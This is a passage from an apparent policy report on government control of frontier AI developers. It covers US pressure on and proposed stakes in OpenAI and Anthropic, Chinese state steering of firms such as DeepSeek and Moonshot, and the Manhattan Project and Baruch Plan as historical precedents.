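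A voluntary commitment could still matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If a model caused damage and its developer had never hired an auditor, a plaintiff's lawyer could point to the six companies that had promised to hire one.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the department that had banned Anthropic. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates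 in AI*.

The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027. Its charter, as the Wall Street Journal described it, calls for ways to improve the government's response to incidents "under existing authorities", so the force itself brings no new powers. Clayton told the newspaper that "the risk of not being first is high". That reasoning drives race dynamics and makes the force unlikely to propose rules that would slow anyone down. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the force will consult consumer and religious groups as well as companies.

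Since then, the closest thing to oversight rules has been a timetable. Members of the force met the six signatories on 3 December, and the White House published the agreed dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because the companies choose their own auditors and write their own standards, meeting these deadlines will be only weak evidence that the controls work.

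### What a stake would buy

In June, Trump also showed interest in public shareholdings in the leading AI companies. His administration had already taken about 10 per cent of Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, using money from federal awards that Intel had not yet received. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. About two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, but the chief executive kept his job. Trump clearly had leverage over Intel before the government held any shares, and the shares added few formal powers.

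OpenAI has reportedly offered the government 5 per cent of the company. At its March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $43 billion, nearly five times what the government paid for its Intel shares. The government's votes would have little influence, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. The right to sue over the company's public purpose might be more useful. Delaware law gives this right only to shareholders with at least 2 per cent, so the government would qualify unless it gave up the right as part of the deal.

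Bernie Sanders's levy would be much larger. Half of OpenAI would be worth about $426 billion at the March valuation, and half of Anthropic about $1 trillion, though both figures are probably too high, since investors would pay less for the shares once they expected the levy. In an ordinary company, half the votes would let the government block a merger, and one more vote would let it choose the board. But Anthropic's founders could still outvote the government, and they and the trust would still choose the directors. If Congress took half the ordinary shares and left these arrangements alone, the public would own half of Anthropic's wealth but could not stop a training run. To get control as well, Congress would have to override the companies' charters.

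A large stake would also give the government a reason not to use its other powers. If a public fund held half of Anthropic and regulators ordered a pause in training that lowered the share price by a tenth, the fund would lose $100 billion. Governments with state oil companies face the same problem. A golden share, with its safety veto, would avoid most of this conflict, but the government would give up the income that makes public ownership popular.

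### Should the government take over?

Sanders sees public ownership as a way to share the wealth from AI. A tax on profits would currently collect very little of that wealth from Anthropic, because the company roughly breaks even on its operations while its owners have gained hundreds of billions of dollars on paper. Public shares would capture that gain immediately. A tax on the owners' gains could do much the same without making the government a shareholder, so the argument supports a public claim on the money better than it supports the government running the company.

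Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, has long argued for public AI on grounds of accountability. Governments would develop models in the open, giving citizens an alternative to systems built for profit. This would be less drastic than seizing the existing companies, and probably cheaper, but a public model would not restrain a dangerous private one.

A better argument for taking control comes from the companies' own warnings. When Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations, it accepted that some models are too dangerous to sell like ordinary products. The Cairo Review argues that by doing so Anthropic conceded the central premise of state control. That admission gives the state a strong claim to a say over releases, but ownership needs more justification, since governments license drugs and nuclear power stations without owning the firms that make or run them.

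Adam Thierer points out that every major technology brings calls for central control. This is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't settle whether AI should be centralized, because governments did take control of nuclear weapons and few people now wish they had left them to the market. David Sacks, Trump's first AI czar, offered a more practical argument in November 2025, when he ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies. He said that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and that others would replace any that failed. Merging them into one national company would remove those replacements, but it would also remove the rivalry that makes it hard to pause development.

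The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, sides with Thierer. The usual free-market worry is that a government with shares in one company will favour it over the rest. The Pentagon could steer contracts towards it, or the Commerce Department could restrict a rival's exports. The problem is most serious when the government owns part of only one company, as it would under OpenAI's offer. A levy on all the large developers would leave less room for favouritism among them, but a start-up would still have to compete against companies that the state partly owned.

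Sacks has also said that he worries less about machines getting out of control than about an Orwellian AI that distorts the truth for people in power. The Anthropic dispute makes that concern easier to take seriously. The government wanted Anthropic to remove its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and would not have needed to ask if it had owned the company. Defenders of the Pentagon can answer that it asked only for lawful uses, and that elected officials should decide what the armed forces do. They have a point about who should decide, but a promise to stay within the law protects people only as well as the law does, and Rozenshtein argues that Congress has never set proper rules for military AI.

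Closer ties between Washington and the AI companies could confirm Beijing's existing suspicion that the companies are part of a national-security project. The Cairo Review argues that each new tie makes it easier for China to see them this way and to draw its own companies closer in response. Soft nationalisation can have this effect even without a change of ownership.

### What would bind a president

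The courts have restrained the administration only in part. A court in California struck down one of Hegseth's two designations, but its final ruling came nearly six months after he signed it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges in Washington asked only whether his decision was reasonable, and read unclear wording in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to one possible operation, was enough to meet that test. Export controls face even less scrutiny, because Congress has exempted them from most of the law under which courts normally review agencies' decisions. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but the Washington court rejected Anthropic's.

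A president may not need to win in court to make an AI company comply. Companies that disobey an order under the Defense Production Act risk criminal penalties, so Anthropic would probably have had to comply under protest while it asked a judge for emergency relief. Rozenshtein suspects that the legal uncertainty itself helps the government, because a credible threat can change a company's behaviour before anyone tests the law.

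Congress can check that Act simply by letting it expire. In December 2025 it extended the Act by only eight months, to 30 September 2026, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Any order after that date depends on a further renewal, and each renewal is a chance to add limits. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would extend the Act for five years, which would give Congress fewer such chances. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, who belong to the Senate's minority party, could answer Hegseth's threat only with a statement. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes their warning that using the Act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support.

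Agencies within the executive branch have little independence. The Super Intelligence Force answers to the president, and its members include the head of an agency that investigates AI companies. In November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which will be the department's main contact with Clayton's force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* notes that, when the task force asks, prosecutors should tell it before they open an AI case or bring charges. Such coordination is normal in government, but it also means that officials who want a favour from an AI company would be in regular touch with those who can prosecute it.

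Private companies have so far also been able to check the government by refusing its demands. The Pentagon could ban Claude, but it did not get Claude on its own terms, and according to the former officials' brief, it remained interested in Mythos after the ban. A full takeover would remove this check, because the companies' managers would work for the president. Congress could replace it by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, which would bind the government whoever owned the models. Rozenshtein thinks that if Congress had done so earlier, Hegseth would never have made his threat.

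## China: companies under state direction

Founders and private shareholders control most of China's leading AI developers, much as in the United States. But a Chinese company would find it far harder than Anthropic did to refuse its government, because the state has many ways to direct a firm it does not own. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that Beijing has less need than Washington to take over companies.

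### Who owns the developers

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, surprised its American rivals in early 2025 with cheap and capable models. For years its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund and rejected outside investors. He turned to them in 2026 to pay for computing capacity and better staff benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*.

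DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June, raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including about 20 billion from Liang himself. Most investors had to pay into a partnership that he manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund that bought its stake directly and kept its votes, as The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* explains. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* says the fund is also exempt from the five-year rule, but notes that Reuters could not verify these terms.

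The fund paid about 980 million yuan, which would buy less than 0.3 per cent of DeepSeek at the valuation implied by a later stock-exchange filing. The fund cannot outvote Liang with a stake that small, but a direct shareholder normally receives accounts and notice of meetings, so the stake may be more useful to officials as a source of information.

State investors supplied about 27 per cent of the second round, which raised 105.5 billion yuan in October, compared with 2 per cent of the first, according to 杨 (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*, a summary of reporting by The Information. They included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. Company records show that the investors' joint vehicle holds 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek, and its members again have no votes, as 郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The state investors' share of that holding is a little under 5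 per cent of the company.

| Developer and models | Who controls it | State money |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, its founder | The national AI fund, with votes; state telecoms and finance companies, without |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | A partnership of senior managers, which nominates most of the directors; the shares trade in New York and Hong Kong | A state fund took 1 per cent of a media subsidiary in 2023 |
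| Moonshot (Kimi) | Its founder, Yang Zhilin, with private investors that include Alibaba and Tencent | The national AI fund, according to press reports |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | Founders from Tsinghua University, with many outside shareholders; the shares trade in Hong Kong | Investment funds of several Chinese cities |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Lei Jun, its founder, who holds most of the votes; the shares trade in Hong Kong | No controlling stake |

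The national fund is backing competing companies. It was reportedly among the main investors when Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July (민, 2026, *‘키미 K3 흥행’ 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다*). It has also agreed to invest in Kling, the video-generation business of the app company Kuaishou (TechNode, 2026, *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment*). The government would have little reason to fund several rivals if it wanted a single national laboratory. The fund is also small for the task. It started in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, or roughly $9 billion, about a hundredth of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend, mostly on computing.

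The state supports AI companies more by providing infrastructure than by owning shares in them. According to the Cairo Review, the agency in charge of the largest state-owned enterprises is pushing them to build computing capacity. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 provides for the government to buy computing services and for compute to be monitored and allocated nationally. State laboratories such as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory also train models, but private companies made the Chinese models that come closest to the American frontier. Seven ministries are running an open competition for work on 24 technical tasks in areas including AI, humanoid robots and computing power. They say they will judge entrants on technical ability and commercial promise ahead of company size or patents.

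### How Beijing directs a private company

The most routine control is registration. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first assess its safety and file the results with the cyberspace regulator. A technical standard requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden prompts, many of them political, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it ought to answer. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Because the rules exempt research and any model that the public in China cannot use, they give officials a say over domestic release but not over training.

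The Communist Party also has a presence inside companies. Its constitution calls for a party branch in any firm with three or more party members, and company law requires the firm to support the branch's activities. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. A branch in a private firm has no such formal power, so its influence depends on how much the managers want official favour, which they have good reason to want. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Liang, Lei Jun and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, to a meeting of leading entrepreneurs, a little over four years after regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ma's finance company.

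Beijing can also take a small stake with special rights, usually 1 per cent with a board seat. State funds took such stakes in a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 and an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023, both of which handle media content. The reported terms of the DeepSeek investment do not include a board seat or a veto.

The government can block the sale of an AI company without owning any shares in it. Manus, an AI agent made by the Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect, drew wide attention in March 2025. Within months the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and closed its services in China, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 an office of China's economic planning agency banned the takeover and ordered the parties to undo it. ECNS's *What is China really blocking with the Manus deal ban?* (2026), an analysis from state media, defends the decision by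 arguing that engineers in China had done most of the early research. The reviewers based their decision on where the technology came from and ignored the company's place of registration.

Meta said the deal was lawful, but on 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Beijing had thus reversed the completed sale of a Singaporean company to an American one. *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta* (Lim, 2026) also mentions plans to stop Chinese technology companies from taking American capital without approval.

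The order against Manus is official, but most of what outsiders know about travel limits comes from unnamed sources. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed permission to go abroad. Officials were deciding whom to restrict based on people's importance to the country as well as their seniority, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which carried the report. Neither the industry ministry nor the two companies responded to questions. In September Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips.

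China also has a published law, but it is narrower. Article 4 of the State Council's new exit and entry rules, in force since 15 September, allows officials to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on export control or technology transfer and may endanger industrial or technological security. 聯合新聞網's *中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門* quotes the article and notes that officials must give the person written reasons, except where this could harm national security or a criminal investigation. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, treats the rules as the legal basis for the wider limits. That seems to stretch the text, which is about people who have broken a rule, while the wider limits also cover engineers who have broken none, and their children.

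Such limits protect know-how but may put off the people Beijing most wants to keep. Bloomberg warned that ambitious engineers might leave earlier in their careers, before anyone thinks them important enough to stop.

Some of the official pressure over chips is public. In July 2025 the cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in its H20 chip, and Reuters later reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports that Donald Trump has said Beijing refuses to let companies buy Nvidia's more powerful H200 because it wants China to develop its own chips. His account warrants some caution because he wanted to sell the H200 to China.

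The pressure has only partly worked. DeepSeek's V4 model runs on Huawei chips, but foreign suppliers still hold more than half of China's market for AI accelerators. Chinese makers hold 41 per cent, according to a figure from the research firm IDC reported in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. DeepSeek reportedly doubled the size of its second funding round partly because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive, which suggests it still uses them. A White House official has also accused Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on restricted Nvidia chips.

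The companies do not always do what the state wants. In September the cyberspace regulator was reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's best-known developers, had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). That would have sent Chinese data to an American model.

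### How far behind, and who can use the models

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. It used its capabilities index to measure how long Chinese developers took to match each American advance. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, citing outside data. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the two estimates overlap, but the institute was not comparing countries.

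Both figures predate Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Moonshot claimed that K3 outperformed every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks, a first for a Chinese open model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. These comparisons also leave out models that a company keeps to itself or offers only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so the American lead may be longer than it appears.

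It is hard to tell from the lag whether state direction speeds up or slows down development. Chinese developers have less money and fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, and either shortage could account for a delay of several months. DeepSeek's record second funding round raised about $16 billion, while Anthropic's listing and private share sale raised more than $100 billion.

Chinese developers have done more than the leading American ones to spread access abroad. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, and anyone may download, change and host them, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). A foreign hospital that runs K3 on its own machines is safe from a sudden restriction like the one that took Fable 5 offline.

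Running such a model still takes expensive equipment. K3's 2.8 trillion weights fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than one AI chip holds. Many poorer countries would have to rent servers or pay somebody else to run the model. DeepSeek's own service charges roughly a thirty-fifth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for the text it produces, but Moonshot charges about as much for K3 as Anthropic does for its mid-range Sonnet models.

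Foreign users also get a model that somebody else has shaped. The US Commerce Department's testing centre found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The centre belongs to a rival government, but because the weights are public, others can repeat its tests and skilled users can retrain the model. They cannot influence the next model, however. Liang has told investors that he will keep releasing open models, but he could change his mind or officials could overrule him, and no foreign government has a say in the decision.

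### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has invited other governments to join a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It proposed the organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) reports ten African and twelve Asian members and also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. The United States is not a member. The group is much broader and poorer than the nine rich founders in Forethought's plan.

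The organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai. According to Xinhua, its purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. Nothing in that account suggests that members must pool money or compute, or that the organisation would train models or inspect data centres, so for now it looks like a forum. Members could gain training, technical help or early access to Chinese systems, which would be useful to a country with no developers of its own. But they would gain no control over DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose owners are not parties to the agreement.

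### Signs of a state AGI project

American proposals for a national AGI project often assume that China already has one or soon will. Some evidence supports this. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang tells investors AGI is his goal. The state's share of his funding has grown quickly. Officials reportedly treat leading engineers as national assets, and a system for dispatching compute across the country could one day send most of it to a single developer. In June 2025, an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services.

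The evidence against this is better documented. The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* reports that Moonshot is preparing to list in Hong Kong, with Goldman Sachs among its banks. DeepSeek has hired a broker for a listing in Shanghai. Official plans stress using AI in factories, services and government more than racing to AGI. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved with the military, and contrasts this with the Pentagon's use of Claude. Because that finding concerns only deep involvement, it does not rule out the more limited help the American official alleged.

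Open weights are the hardest fact to reconcile with a secret state project. When Moonshot published K3's weights, it let American companies study one of China's best models for free. Beijing allowed this, although it has shown with Manus that it will act when it thinks technology is leaking abroad. A secret laboratory could exist alongside the public companies, and China has built strategic weapons in secret before. But such a laboratory would need many scarce chips and some of the same few engineers, and a project near the frontier would probably leave traces in the markets for both.

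Beijing could still turn to harder measures. The Cairo Review lists five developments that might lead it to do so, including a crisis over Taiwan, a lab that becomes indispensable while resisting official guidance, and an American breakthrough that leaves China dependent on private firms with other priorities. Even then, it predicts tighter licensing, compulsory access for officials and controlled allocation of compute before any formal takeover. The first outward sign of a Chinese AGI project might therefore be DeepSeek ceasing to publish its weights while Liang still owned the company.

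## The Manhattan Project and the failed plan for international control

People who imagine a government building AI in secret usually have the Manhattan Project in mind. It is the clearest historical case of the nationalised model, since the United States government owned the main plants, set the goal and kept the bombs. Less than a year after the first explosion, the same government proposed handing the technology to an international authority, so this history is also relevant to the multinational model.

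### An army project with private contractors

Franklin Roosevelt set up a committee to study uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him that Germany might be working on a bomb. Scientists led the work for more than two years. In June 1942 Roosevelt gave the Army Corps of Engineers the job of building the factories, and in September the army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history for the US Department of Energy, the previous commander had put off buying a site in Tennessee, but Groves secured it within two days, along with a higher priority for scarce materials.

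Private companies built and ran most of the plants. Stone & Webster, an engineering firm, built the factory that separated uranium with giant magnets, and Tennessee Eastman, part of the photographic company Kodak, operated it. Groves also wanted the chemical company DuPont to produce plutonium. DuPont's managers told him that mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely, but they accepted the work for a profit of one dollar. The contractors had a lot of influence over how things were built, but almost no say in what the project was for.

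A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest, or plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor. In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders had four possible methods and could not tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all four. They dropped one, the centrifuge, in November. The other three went from the laboratory to full-sized factories without the usual pilot plants.

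All of the methods ran into trouble. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the first set of magnets, and Groves shut the plant down in December 1943. Gaseous diffusion required forcing uranium gas through a very fine barrier, and for a long time the project had no barrier that worked. In 1944 Groves added a method the navy had been developing separately, and gave a contractor ninety days to get a plant with 2,142 columns running. He ended up combining the uranium plants, feeding one plant's slightly enriched output into another. The first design for a plutonium bomb also failed, and in July 1944 the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, reorganised to work on a different one.

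The project's leaders had once considered funding only the electromagnetic method of enriching uranium. If they had done so, they might have had no bomb by 1945. Any single project risks relying on the wrong method, and Groves reduced that risk by funding rival methods at the same time, at great expense.

The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and had cost about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* puts the wartime cost at $30 billion to $50 billion in today's money. Anthropic raised more than twice that from its stock-market listing and private share sale. More than 90% of the project's spending went on factories and nuclear material. Similarly, most of Anthropic's spending commitments are for compute.

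Roosevelt approved the full construction programme on 28 December 1942, and the first test took place just over thirty months later, on 16 July 1945. Vannevar Bush, who ran America's wartime research, had told Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945, so the project missed that forecast by about two weeks. But his report itemised only $500 million in costs, less than a quarter of the final bill.

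The thirty months exclude a long period of preparation. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* argues that no single decision created the project and that most of its essential pieces were in place by January 1942. The bomb took three and a half years from that date and nearly six from the creation of the uranium committee.

### Why it was so fast

The war gave Groves powers that no peacetime manager has. The army bought 59,000 acres in Tennessee and removed the families who lived there. Because copper was scarce, the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets. Gosling calls secrecy a blessing in disguise, because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for normal politics. He had money as long as the White House supported him. A government building AI data centres in peacetime would have to argue about land, electricity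 and cost in public.

Groves also knew what he was trying to make. On 2 December 1942, nearly four weeks before Roosevelt's final approval, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The science still had large gaps, and estimates of how much material a bomb would need doubled in 1942 and tripled in 1943. But everyone agreed on what would count as success, and a single test could show whether the project had achieved it. AGI has no such test, because researchers disagree about what would qualify and a model can pass one demanding benchmark while failing at ordinary work. The head of an AGI project could therefore spend a fortune without knowing how much work remained.

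Finally, the project had a single customer, the government, which wanted a few bombs in time for the war and would accept almost any price. Groves could therefore settle a factory's design before the research behind it was finished and pay for changes later. An AI company with millions of users has to care about price and reliability, but those users also pay for its next model. A project with one customer depends on that customer's continued interest. Staff and spending at the Manhattan Project fell rapidly after the autumn of 1945.

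Fear of a German bomb caused much of the hurry and led people to take risks. Arthur Compton, who directed the work in Chicago, had Fermi's reactor built under a university sports stand in the middle of the city without telling Groves or the committee responsible. They found out in November 1942 and let the work go ahead after spending several days satisfying themselves that the reaction would not run out of control.

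The race with Germany was largely imaginary, because the German programme had foundered by the middle of 1942, before Groves took command. The Allies had little reliable intelligence about it until a special mission reached Europe in 1944. The news that Germany was not building a bomb changed very little, because by then the project had factories and a schedule, and the Allies were also fighting Japan. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in the British team, left the project when he learned the news, but almost nobody else did.

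### Who knew, and who could stop it

Congressional leaders secretly passed $800 million for the Manhattan Project, and only seven or eight members of Congress knew about it, according to *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, a Statecraft interview. Nick Bostrom (2025) adds in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that even these members received very little information. Harry Truman investigated wartime spending as a senator, but dropped an inquiry into one of the project's plants when the Secretary of War asked him to. According to the National Park Service, he first learned what the project was for in April 1945, the day after Roosevelt's death made him president.

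Less than four months later, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 people at once, and the toll reached 140,000 by the end of the year. In June, scientists in Chicago had urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. A committee of officials and advisers recommended using it without warning, and the scientists had no power to delay its use. Truman could have stopped the bombing, but he had little time to learn about the weapon and heard mostly from people who had spent years building it.

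Secrecy kept the project hidden from Congress more effectively than from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, and other agents passed secrets to Moscow. Gosling dates the first Soviet reports on the project to the summer of 1942. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that America had a powerful new weapon, Stalin showed little surprise. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) indicates the scale of the security problem, although its figure includes careless talk as well as spying.

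Groves accidentally helped the Soviet programme. In August 1945 he supported the publication of the Smyth Report, an official account of how the bomb worked, partly to justify the cost and partly to set limits on what people could discuss. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. It also describes how Groves cut a passage about an unexpected problem with the reactors at Hanford, Washington, from the second edition, and how Soviet readers found the passage by comparing the two editions.

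Government control therefore doesn't guarantee good security. The army had guarded sites, wartime censorship and a workforce that mostly did not know what it was making, and it still failed to keep the secret from the Soviet Union, which became America's main rival.

Congress regained some control over the project after the war, when the government had already built the bomb and used it twice. A bill supported by the army would have kept a strong military role and made breaking security rules punishable by ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it. Congress instead passed Senator Brien McMahon's Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. The act gave the government's nuclear monopoly to a five-member civilian commission, which took over from the army on 1 January 1947.

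### What Britain's share was worth

Britain was ahead in 1941, when its scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and helped persuade the Americans. The United States suggested a joint project that autumn, but the British were in no hurry to accept. By late 1942 the Americans had overtaken them and were holding back information. Britain lacked the resources for a full programme of its own while fighting the war, so it had to negotiate from a much weaker position.

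Roosevelt and Winston Churchill settled the terms at Quebec in August 1943. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without the other's consent. A joint committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Churchill accepted that the American president would decide what commercial benefit Britain received after the war. British scientists then joined the American project. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, the two leaders signed a note promising to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat.

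In July 1945, Britain consented to the use of the bomb on Japan. Nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. The promise to collaborate did not last much longer, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 severely restricted the sharing of nuclear information with any foreign country and made no exception for Britain. Most of the legislators who voted for it did not know about the Quebec Agreement, because Roosevelt had kept it secret and never asked Congress to approve it. McMahon later said he would have written the law differently if he had known.

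Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. A year later it gave up its right to be consulted about American use of nuclear weapons, in return for limited technical cooperation and a settlement over uranium. It tested its first bomb in October 1952. Full nuclear cooperation with the United States resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

Britain's experience is a fairly bleak precedent for a junior partner in a multinational AI project. Its rights rested on a secret promise between Roosevelt and Churchill, and by the end of July 1945 Roosevelt had died and Churchill had lost an election. Congress would have been less likely to override a ratified treaty by accident, though it could still have done so deliberately. Britain kept its scientists' knowledge and some influence over uranium supplies, and it used both to recover part of what it had lost.

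### The plan for an international owner

Some scientists wanted to involve the Soviet Union before anyone had a bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the project and begin talks on controlling atomic energy. They rejected the idea that September at Hyde Park, where they also agreed that their two countries would keep working together on atomic energy. Later that month, Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that America's lead would last only three or four years, and Bush thought that leaving out the Soviet Union could start an arms race.

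After Hiroshima, international control of atomic energy became American policy. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on it, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led its expert advisers. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, did much of the thinking. They completed their report in March 1946.

The advisers believed that inspection alone would not be enough. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to watch a legal factory for signs of cheating. They proposed putting every dangerous activity under an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own the uranium mines, refineries and enrichment plants, and do its own research on weapons. Governments could still run safer reactors under licence. If a government opened its own enrichment plant, that alone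 would break the rules, and inspectors would not need to prove what the plant was for.

In case the agreement collapsed, the advisers also proposed spreading the authority's plants among several countries, so that no single country would gain a large advantage if governments seized the plants on their territory. They assumed that the authority could treat nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which turned out to be impossible. They left open how to punish a country that cheated.

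Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch opened his speech on 14 June 1946 by describing "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). By then he had changed the plan considerably. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no veto to protect them, and he left mining and refining to private industry. Five days after the speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a very different plan. The table compares the three proposals, drawing on Gosling and on Zaidi and Dafoe.

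| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous activities | An international authority, which also owns all mines and refineries | An international authority, which only licenses or inspects the rest | National governments, under a ban on atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | In stages, once the authority exists | In stages, after each new control takes effect | Within three months of the treaty coming into force |
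| How to punish violators | Left open | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack | Each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Left open | None on atomic matters | Stays in place |

Neither side moved much over the next six months. At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Their abstention was enough to block it, because the Security Council still had to act and the Soviet Union had a veto there. The talks continued until November 1949, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb that August, four years after Hiroshima, as Bush and Conant had predicted. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

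### Why it failed

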